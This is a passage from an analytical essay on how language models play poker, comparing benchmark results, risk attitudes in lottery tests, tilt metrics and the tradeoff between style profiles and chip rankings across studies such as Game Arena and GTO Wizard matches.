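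Another part of the study varied the gambles' expected value and spread separately, as the matched poker decisions above do. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious, and Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the stakes and spread increased.

A third test, with larger sums of money, gave a different picture. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which rose from $10 to $10 million. The risk premium is the share of the expected value that a model would give up to avoid the gamble:

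| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 was considerably more cautious than a player with logarithmic utility and no other money, who would pay a premium of 13%. Yet in the test that varied spread, Sonnet was nearly neutral, while Llama responded to the stakes. That test used smaller sums, but this can't explain the whole difference, because Sonnet paid a 10% premium even at $10 in the other test. The wording of the question probably matters too.

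The choice can also depend on who receives the payoff. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself but 7.98 when choosing for a person. Kimi K3's fell further, from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't change. A model playing poker with a user's money might therefore play differently from one playing only for chips.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar split in an experiment with 20 models and 360 people. Each chose between pairs of gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximizes expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options, whether the question described gains or losses, and the kind of explanation it asked for.

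The experiment also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. All the leading models then moved away from maximizing expected payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further. Poker is more like working from the list, since a player has to infer an opponent's habits from earlier bets. A model that is risk-neutral in a lottery with stated odds may therefore not be risk-neutral in poker.

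Older models were often cautious in these tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini demographic details about people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to predict those people's lottery choices. The predictions were more risk-averse than the real choices. But this is better evidence of how the models predict people's behavior than of how they would play themselves.

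### Whether lottery choices predict poker style

The evidence so far suggests that a model's poker style doesn't show its tolerance for risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to risk-neutral in lotteries, and so are OpenAI's full-size models from GPT-5.1 onwards. If attitude to risk determined how many hands a model enters, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 should enter a similar share. In self-play, however, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and DeepSeek no more than about 23%. DeepSeek also entered far fewer hands as the blinds rose. The lottery and poker studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but a small update is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

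A more plausible explanation is that the models disagree about which hands are profitable. A lottery prompt contains everything needed to calculate the expected gain, but in poker a model has to estimate how often opponents will fold and how well its hand will do on later cards. Two risk-neutral models can make very different estimates and therefore play in opposite styles.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent. They also tested only gambles with even odds, while poker players often face long odds. To compare the two settings directly, a researcher could offer the same model the same bet as a lottery and as a poker decision. The model would first choose whether to pay 100 chips for a 40% chance of getting back 300, then face the equivalent call on the river. If it accepts the lottery but folds the hand, dislike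 of risk is a poor explanation for the fold.

### Play after a loss

People often gamble more recklessly after losing, which poker players call tilt. Some language models at least write as if they do the same. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a slot machine, and a program searched their responses for phrases about winning back losses. Five of the six models used such phrases more often when they could choose their bet size, and all six did when the prompt gave them a goal.

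The pattern was weaker when the program counted only decisions made right after a loss. Free choice of bet size still made the phrases more common in five models, by 5 to 18 percentage points, but the goal did so in only four. The search terms came from the responses of one model, LLaMA, so the program may have missed other models' wording for the same idea. Counting phrases also doesn't measure betting itself, although LLaMA's responses sometimes gave recovering its money as the reason for a sharp increase in its stake.

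Singla and colleagues measured tilt in poker with a composure score, which compares a model's play after bad losses with its usual play:

composure = 1 − min(1, 0.6 × relative change in entry rate + 0.4 × relative change in aggression factor)

The score uses the size of both changes, so increases and decreases count the same. In the paper's example, a player's entry rate rises from 40% to 52% after losses and its aggression factor rises from 1.80 to 2.10. These are relative changes of 0.30 and 0.17, which give a score of 0.75. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.89, but all seven models were within 0.024 of one another, which is too close to rank them.

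The score is a poor measure of risk tolerance because it measures the size of a change in play but not its direction. A player whose entry rate fell from 40% to 28% would lose as many points as one whose rate rose from 40% to 52%, though only the second might be chasing losses.

The definition of a bad loss is also very broad. It includes losing with equity above 0.60, which most players would call bad luck, but also losing any pot of more than 30 chips after raising before the flop. Thirty chips is three big blinds at the start of a session and less than a third of one at the end, so by then almost every lost hand that the player raised before the flop counts.

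After each loss, the program compares the next seven hands with all the hands in the session except the first three. That baseline includes the hands after losses, which hides much of the change in play. Suppose a player normally enters 20% of hands but enters 40% after a loss, and that 12 of the 17 baseline hands follow a loss. The baseline rate is then 34%, so the relative change is only 0.17 instead of 1. If the player's aggression factor stayed the same, it would score 0.90 despite doubling its entry rate, which is a higher score than any model received in the experiment.

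Another problem is that the blinds rise every five hands in Poker Arena, so the seven hands after a loss always include an increase unless the session is nearly over. The loss also leaves the player with fewer chips. Both changes shrink its stack relative to the blinds, and a sensible player would respond to that even if the loss had no other effect.

A language model's only information about earlier hands is in its prompt, so a fairer test would change that history and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The experimenter can give the model the same cards, stack and blinds after either one large loss or a series of small ones. If the model calls or raises more often after the large loss, it is probably chasing its losses, and if it folds more often, the loss has made it more cautious.

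## Comparing models by profile and by winnings

Two players can lose at about the same rate while playing in opposite ways. When Provost and colleagues tested language models against GTO Wizard's near-equilibrium program, Grok 4 lost 60 bb/100, and a program that always folds lost 65. Grok's result has a standard error of 7.7 bb/100, so the gap could easily be luck. Provost and colleagues don't report how many hands Grok entered, but it entered 92% in Game Arena, which is also heads-up.

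Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues provide a clearer case because they measured style and winnings in the same hands. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked next to each other, losing 15 and 19 bb/100 with overlapping margins of error, but they played differently. Gemini entered 55% of hands and Grok entered 81%. When the opponent raised from the button, Gemini folded 44% of the time and re-raised 6%, while Grok folded 23% and re-raised 31%. Anyone trying to improve or beat the two models would have to treat them differently.

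### Published profiles side by side

Several studies report which models were at the extremes. Vals AI ran 17 models at ten-seat tables for 20,000 hands. PokerBattle.ai, a five-day contest in 2025, had nine models play at four nine-handed tables. According to van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, the poker player Victoria Livschitz later analysed the contest's hands.

| Study | Seats | Tightest, by entry rate | Loosest, by entry rate | Most aggressive |
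|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 55% | GPT-5.2, 96% | Grok 4, 3-bet 57% |
| Ohanian | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, 57% | GPT-5.2, 89% | Grok 4.1 pre-flop, raised 65% of hands; DeepSeek overall, raised in 57% of actions |
| *Interactive Benchmarks* | 6 | DeepSeek V3.2, 9.0% | GPT-5 mini, 23.7% | – |
| Poker Arena | 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.8% | GPT-5.4, 32.0% | Grok 4, aggression factor 3.34 |
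| PokerBattle.ai | 9 | – | Llama 4, over 60% | – |
| Vals AI | 10 | – | – | Grok 4.1 Fast, 57.2% of post-flop actions |

Because the number of seats affects entry rates so much, only the order within each study is comparable.

That order is fairly consistent for three companies. An OpenAI model was the loosest in four of the six studies, and GPT-5.4 was also the loosest in the experiments by Rong and colleagues. Google's models were usually the tightest. In Game Arena, two of them were the tightest of the ten models, and Vals AI also describes the Gemini models it tested as conservative. xAI's Grok models came first on at least one measure of aggression in all four studies that measured it, but not on every measure. In Ohanian's matches, Grok 4.1 raised most often before the flop, while DeepSeek raised most often overall.

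The Poker Arena evidence for this order is inconsistent. Singla and colleagues also publish entry rates by seat, and averaging these across the seven seats reverses the result, making GPT-5.4 the tightest model, at 41%, and Gemini the second loosest, at 46%. The overall rates are more believable because other experiments found the same order. Gemini also won only 9.7% of hands while GPT-5.4 won 18%, which fits Gemini playing tight and GPT-5.4 playing loose.

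DeepSeek's models played differently across tests, which used different versions and reasoning settings, so one profile cannot describe them all. V3.2 was the tightest of six models in *Interactive Benchmarks* and the third tightest of ten in Game Arena. Vals AI found V3.2 selective but highly aggressive with reasoning on, and described the older V3.1 as conservative. In Ohanian's matches, a DeepSeek chat model entered more than 80% of hands and raised in 57% of its actions.

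The same model version can play differently in different experiments. GPT-5.2 was the loosest model in both heads-up studies, but it was more passive before the flop in Ohanian's, where it raised in 35% of hands. In Game Arena, its rates on the button and in the big blind imply that it raised before the flop in at least 60% of hands. Game Arena's prompt requested equilibrium play, which may explain much of the gap.

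These are the full pre-flop figures for Game Arena's ten models, which played 900,000 hands in 45 pairings. The last three columns describe the big blind's response to a raise from the button:

| Model | Winnings, bb/100 | Entry rate | Raises on the button | Folds | Calls | 3-bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 92% | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% | 87% | 22% | 44% | 34% |
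| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% | 95% | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% | 88% | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% | 89% | 14% | 69% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 69% | 72% | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 79% | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55% | 53% | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81% | 84% | 23% | 45% | 31% |
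| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 98% | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The entry rates seem to exclude walks. If they do, the rates for eight models match those calculated from the other columns to within one percentage point. GPT-5.2 and o3 entered more hands than their raises and big-blind play account for, so they probably also limped with 8% to 10% of their hands on the button.

All the models in these studies have successors. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) compares two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, over 2,000 hands of poker. GPT checked or called in 56.2% of its actions and bet or raised in 29.4%. Claude checked or called in 38.6% and bet or raised in 49.6%. If the remaining actions were folds, GPT folded 14% of the time and Claude 12%, so they differed mainly in how often they bet or raised rather than checked or called.

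Their Game Arena predecessors showed the opposite pattern before the flop, with GPT-5.2 3-betting nearly three times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison covers a single pre-flop decision, while the other covers all actions. Still, the two results don't support the idea that OpenAI's models are always more aggressive than Anthropic's, or the reverse.

### Which styles win

In Game Arena, looser models tended to win more. The rank correlation between entry rate and winnings is 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means they are reversed. With ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

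GPT-5 mini greatly weakens the pattern, because it was the third loosest model and lost by far the most. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.85, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But dropping a model because it breaks the pattern makes the result look stronger than it is. A safer conclusion is that entering few hands was costly in these heads-up games, but entering many did not guarantee a profit.

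GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 had similar entry rates, and both raised more than 90% of hands on the button, yet their winnings differed by 141 bb/100. GPT-5 mini's opponents folded to its button raises only about 23% of the time on average, so it had to play on in most of the hands it raised, many of them weak. GPT-5.2 was in nearly the same situation but made a large profit. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that play after the flop explains much of the difference. This is plausible, but their style statistics cover only pre-flop play and can't show which later decisions lost GPT-5 mini its chips.

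Tight players could still do well at larger tables. Gemini 3 Flash played a tight and rather passive style and finished third of the 17 models that Vals AI tested. It also won the most in *Interactive Benchmarks*, where six models played 500 hands at each of ten tables. Its profit there was equivalent to 32 bb/100, compared with 5.5 in Game Arena. GPT-5 mini made 22 bb/100 at the same six-seat tables, although it lost heavily in Game Arena.

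These profits are very uncertain. Based on the variation between tables, the 95% margin is about 30 bb/100 for Gemini 3 Flash and 51 for GPT-5 mini, so GPT-5 mini may not have been a winning player. Its average is still far above −95. The entry rates don't explain the change, because 24% is normal for six seats and 90% is only slightly high for two. Different opponents may explain it, and so may the weaker hands that a heads-up player has to play after the flop.

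Vals AI concludes that no single style dominates. GPT-5.2 finished first while playing relatively many hands with steady aggression, and DeepSeek V3.2 did well by entering fewer hands and betting large. The clearest failure was Llama 4 Maverick, which played many hands passively, often folded after investing chips, and rarely won at showdown. These examples show that several styles can succeed, but not how much style matters across the 17 models.

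The newer comparison gives another reason not to equate aggression with strength. The more passive GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82, a gap that would occur by chance about 1% of the time if the models were equally strong. But GPT also used more than twice as many reasoning tokens per turn as Claude, and in the board games where Claude did better, Claude used more than GPT. Extra reasoning may therefore explain GPT's poker results better than its passive style does.

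In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern when models wrote poker programs that played one another at six-seat tables. The best models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while weaker models wrote more defensive ones. This is only indirect evidence about the models themselves, because a program may play differently from the way the model that wrote it would.

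### One weak player can decide the ranking

Chips in poker come from other players. In three of the tournaments, most of them came from a single model:

| Tournament | Biggest loser | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Poker Arena | Kimi K2 | 65% |
| Game Arena | GPT-5 mini | 68% |
| Ohanian | DeepSeek | 88% |

A ranking by winnings depends partly on who won the most from the weakest player. In Game Arena, the nine other models averaged +10.5 bb/100, all of it won from GPT-5 mini, because their wins and losses against one another cancel out.

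Grok 4 may have benefited most from playing GPT-5 mini. It won 90% of their 100-hand matches but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It averaged +27 bb/100 over nine equally long pairings, for a total of 244, so it could have won 244 bb/100 against GPT-5 mini and broken even overall against the other eight. GPT-5 mini's losses total 854 across its nine pairings. The published results for each pair give matches won, not chips, so they don't show how much of Grok 4's profit came from GPT-5 mini.

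GPT-5 mini also won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini finished two places higher in the overall ranking. Their profiles suggest that GPT-5 mini did this by winning many small pots uncontested. It raised 98% of its hands on the button, and Gemini folded to 44% of such raises. GPT-5 mini may still have lost chips to Gemini overall, if it lost much more per losing match than it won per winning match.

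DeepSeek was the weak player in Ohanian's matches. It won 64% of its hands, more than any other model, but lost 318 bb/100 and had to buy a new stack 164 times in 5,000 hands. Ohanian attributes this to many small wins and a few large losses, which fits the results. But Ohanian also reports that DeepSeek won pots averaging 706 chips while investing an average of only 156. In a heads-up game, the winner has normally put in at least half the pot, so one of those averages must be wrong.

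PokerBattle.ai had a similar imbalance. Each model started with $100,000, played at blinds of $10 and $20, and bought in for 100 big blinds. Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll early. It entered over 60% of hands, re-raised too often and was reluctant to fold. The other models tried to play more pots against it, so their measured styles partly reflect playing against one very weak opponent.

OpenAI's o3 won that contest with a profit of $36,691 over about 3,800 hands, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok. Its win rate was 48 bb/100. If results varied as much as in Game Arena, the margin of error is also about 48 bb/100. In one hand, o3 held two aces and Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds with two queens. If o3 won it, as van der Hoeven implies, that hand supplied more than a quarter of its profit. Luck could account for much of o3's lead, though TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and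 Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes the victory to the model's consistency. Livschitz also considers the sample too small to draw firm conclusions about strength.

### A different opponent, a different order

Three models played both in Game Arena and against GTO Wizard:

| Model | Against other models, bb/100 | Against GTO Wizard, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | −22 |
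| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −30 |

Grok and Gemini ranked in opposite orders in Game Arena and against GTO Wizard. Grok did better than Gemini by 42 bb/100 in Game Arena and worse by 30 bb/100 against GTO Wizard, and both gaps are too large to plausibly be luck. Grok also finished ahead of Claude in Game Arena and far behind it against GTO Wizard, but the Game Arena lead is within the margin of error, so that pair alone doesn't establish a reversal.

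Grok's results may come from re-raising 57% of the time, which puts pressure on opponents who fold too often or play badly in large pots. A near-equilibrium program makes few such mistakes, so it can win a lot when Grok re-raises with weak hands. Gemini plays cautiously, which loses it many blinds but keeps its weak hands out of large pots.

The GTO Wizard and Game Arena matches differed in more than the opponents. Against GTO Wizard, the models had 200 big blinds instead of 100, which makes mistakes in re-raised pots more expensive. They also saw no earlier hands, and their prompt identified the opponent as a solver but didn't instruct them to play GTO by default. Grok ran with high reasoning against GTO Wizard but with the provider's default settings in Game Arena.

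Reasoning settings alone can change a model's rank. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100 to GTO Wizard with extra-high reasoning and 57.5 without reasoning. The second result is close to those of Grok and the always-fold program, so a table that listed only "GPT-5.4" could rank the model near the top or much lower. An experimenter would have to run the same models with the same prompt, stacks and reasoning settings against both kinds of opponent to isolate the opponent's effect.

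### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues distinguish between expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses chips on average against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is choosing an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely. An equilibrium opponent doesn't exploit this, but an opponent who notices the pattern can.

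In their example, rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock still breaks even against it, because rock wins, loses and draws equally often. But they lose every round to an opponent who has noticed the habit and plays paper.

Kuhn poker shows both kinds of mistake. A second player who calls a bet with the Jack, the lowest card, makes an expected-value mistake because the call always loses another chip. With the Queen, that player should call a bet one time in three, so folding it every time is a frequency mistake. Against an equilibrium opponent who sometimes bets the Jack, the second player loses nothing by this and still wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. But an opponent who notices can bluff with every Jack and check every King, and the second player then loses an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

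GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model's score against it reflects only expected-value mistakes and is a poor guide to how exploitable the model is. GPT-5.3, the best model in the study, lost to it by 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Slumbot, the champion program of 2018, lost to it by 19 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022. GPT-5.3 and Slumbot are about equally strong by this measure, but an adaptive opponent might beat one much more easily than the other.

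Provost and colleagues expect language models to be highly exploitable because the models mix their actions too little and seem to consider each hand in isolation. This is a reasonable inference from the models' range charts, but the benchmark doesn't test it. They propose adding an opponent that learns from earlier hands, which would test it.

A profile can help find frequency mistakes before anyone has exploited them. For example, a model's range chart shows if it re-raises only with its best hands. But the profile can't show how much the model will lose from this habit, because that depends on how quickly an opponent spots it and how well they respond.

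The results for the simplest programs also show why folding can look skilful against a strong opponent. Against GTO Wizard, a program that always checked or called lost 241 bb/100, one that acted at random lost 285, and one that always went all-in lost 381. One that always folded lost only 65. GPT-4, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning and GPT-5.4 Nano all lost more than 100, so any of them could have ranked higher by folding every hand. An entry rate near zero would have revealed that strategy.

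### Does the chip ranking mislead?

Singla and colleagues make the strongest claim for profiles, arguing that ordinary leaderboards "systematically misrank" models' competence. They score each model on nine axes: bet sizing, bluffing, opponent reading, composure, adaptability, prediction, mixing of actions, factual accuracy and position. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but ranked fifth of seven by average score. Grok 4 had the highest average and came second in chips.

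This comparison is between two single scores, the chip total and the average of the profile's nine axes. The average hides differences between models just as chip totals do. A model with excellent bet sizing and terrible positional play can have the same average as one that is mediocre at both. The average also depends on which axes the researchers chose and on giving each one equal weight. Two of the nine measure whether the model names its own hand correctly, so that skill counts twice, while winning chips counts only indirectly.

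The differences between the averages are small too. Grok's is 0.614 and Claude's is 0.575, and the 95% intervals of all seven models overlap between 0.53 and 0.60. Claude's interval is about as wide as one would get by resampling its nine scores. If Singla and colleagues calculated the intervals this way, the intervals measure how sensitive the average is to the choice of axes, but not the luck of the cards within each axis.

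Grok's first place may depend on a single hand. Its overall average is only slightly above 0.610, the midpoint of DeepSeek V3.1's interval. Grok's bluffing score comes from six bluffs, and if one more had failed, its overall average would have dropped by about 0.007, probably putting DeepSeek first.

Singla and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.571 between the average scores and the chip totals, with a p-value of 0.18. Their published ranks give a correlation of 0.50, with a p-value of about 0.25. Both correlations are positive but not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence of a relationship and no evidence that the chip ranking is wrong. With seven models, a correlation of 0.571 has a rough 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be slightly negative or very close.

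Showing that ranking the models by chips is misleading would require a more trustworthy measure of competence. The nine-axis average is not one, because its components have serious problems, such as a bluffing score that rises with weak calls. A better test would be to see which measure from one set of sessions best predicts winnings in another. If the axes predicted future chips better than past chips did, they would have captured skill that the chip ranking missed.

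The explanation for Claude's victory is also doubtful. Singla and colleagues argue that Claude won because its abilities were even, with no serious weakness. But its scores across the axes were only the fourth most even among the seven models. In an appendix, they attribute Claude's high profit and middling average to the variance of poker. Seven of its 50 sessions produced $12,058 of its $15,730 gain, and it lost $1,265 over the last ten sessions. Skill may well have contributed, but these results don't show that evenness was the reason.

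The chip ranking also has problems, even within the same 1,000 hands. GPT-5.4 came fourth by chips, second by sessions won and sixth by average finishing position. The three rankings measure different things. A few very large wins can raise a model's chip total, sessions won counts only first-place finishes, and average position counts a narrow defeat the same as a heavy one.

Vals AI ranks models with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for multiplayer games. TrueSkill represents each model's skill as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty, and updates both according to the order in which players finish. Models with more chips finish higher, and those that run out are placed by when they were eliminated. The size of a win matters only if it changes that order, so one enormous pot can't dominate the ranking the way it can dominate a chip total.

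TrueSkill ratings are harder to interpret than winnings, and a gap that looks large on a leaderboard can represent a modest advantage. GPT-5.2 scored 1,132 and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored 1,090. Vals AI multiplies the original ratings by 40, so this 42-point gap is about one point on the usual scale. With TrueSkill's standard settings, GPT-5.2 would finish above DeepSeek in about 57% of games.

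The case for profiles is stronger when it doesn't rest on a score averaged across axes. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast lost similar amounts in the same tournament but played very differently before the flop, and a higher-ranked model lost to GPT-5 mini because its habits suited GPT-5 mini. These examples show that even a correct ranking omits information that matters for some purposes.

### When to use a ranking and when to use a profile

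Ranking models by winnings is the right way to choose the one most likely to beat known opponents in a known format. It is also the natural way to measure progress. OpenAI's best result against GTO Wizard improved in less than three years from −136 bb/100 with GPT-4 to −16 with GPT-5.3. A change in entry rates could not have shown that, because a model can play more or fewer hands without getting better. Winnings are also the right measure for testing whether new training or advice helps. *PokerSkill* cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half, which matters more than whether the model became tighter.

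A ranking used to choose a model needs to come from games against opponents like those the model will face later. Someone choosing a model to play against other language models should give more weight to Game Arena than to GTO Wizard. The GTO Wizard results are more relevant if the opponents will be strong and hard to exploit. Neither ranking is enough if the opponents will study the model's habits and adapt, because GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt and Game Arena tests adaptation only by other language models over 100 hands.

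A model's profile is more useful than its winnings for predicting what it will do or finding out why it loses. Gemini 3 Pro's high fold rate in the big blind suggests a specific fault to correct, while a loss of 15 bb/100 doesn't. Profiles are also useful for checking whether a new prompt or version has changed a model's play, because play can change without affecting winnings, and the rates in a profile can be measured over far fewer hands than winnings can.

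A profile can also help in choosing between models with similar winnings. Grok 4 and o3 won similar amounts, but Grok re-raised much more often and its results varied more, so someone who wants steadier results has a reason to prefer o3. The profile helps less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are close in the Game Arena ranking and have similar pre-flop rates.

The individual rates are more useful than a combined style score, and the winnings should appear beside those rates, with their margin of error and the opponents' names. GPT-5 mini's winnings show a serious problem in its heads-up play, and its pre-flop rates make excessive folding an unlikely cause. The next step would be to examine its bets, calls and folds after the flop, starting with the weak hands it raised on the button.
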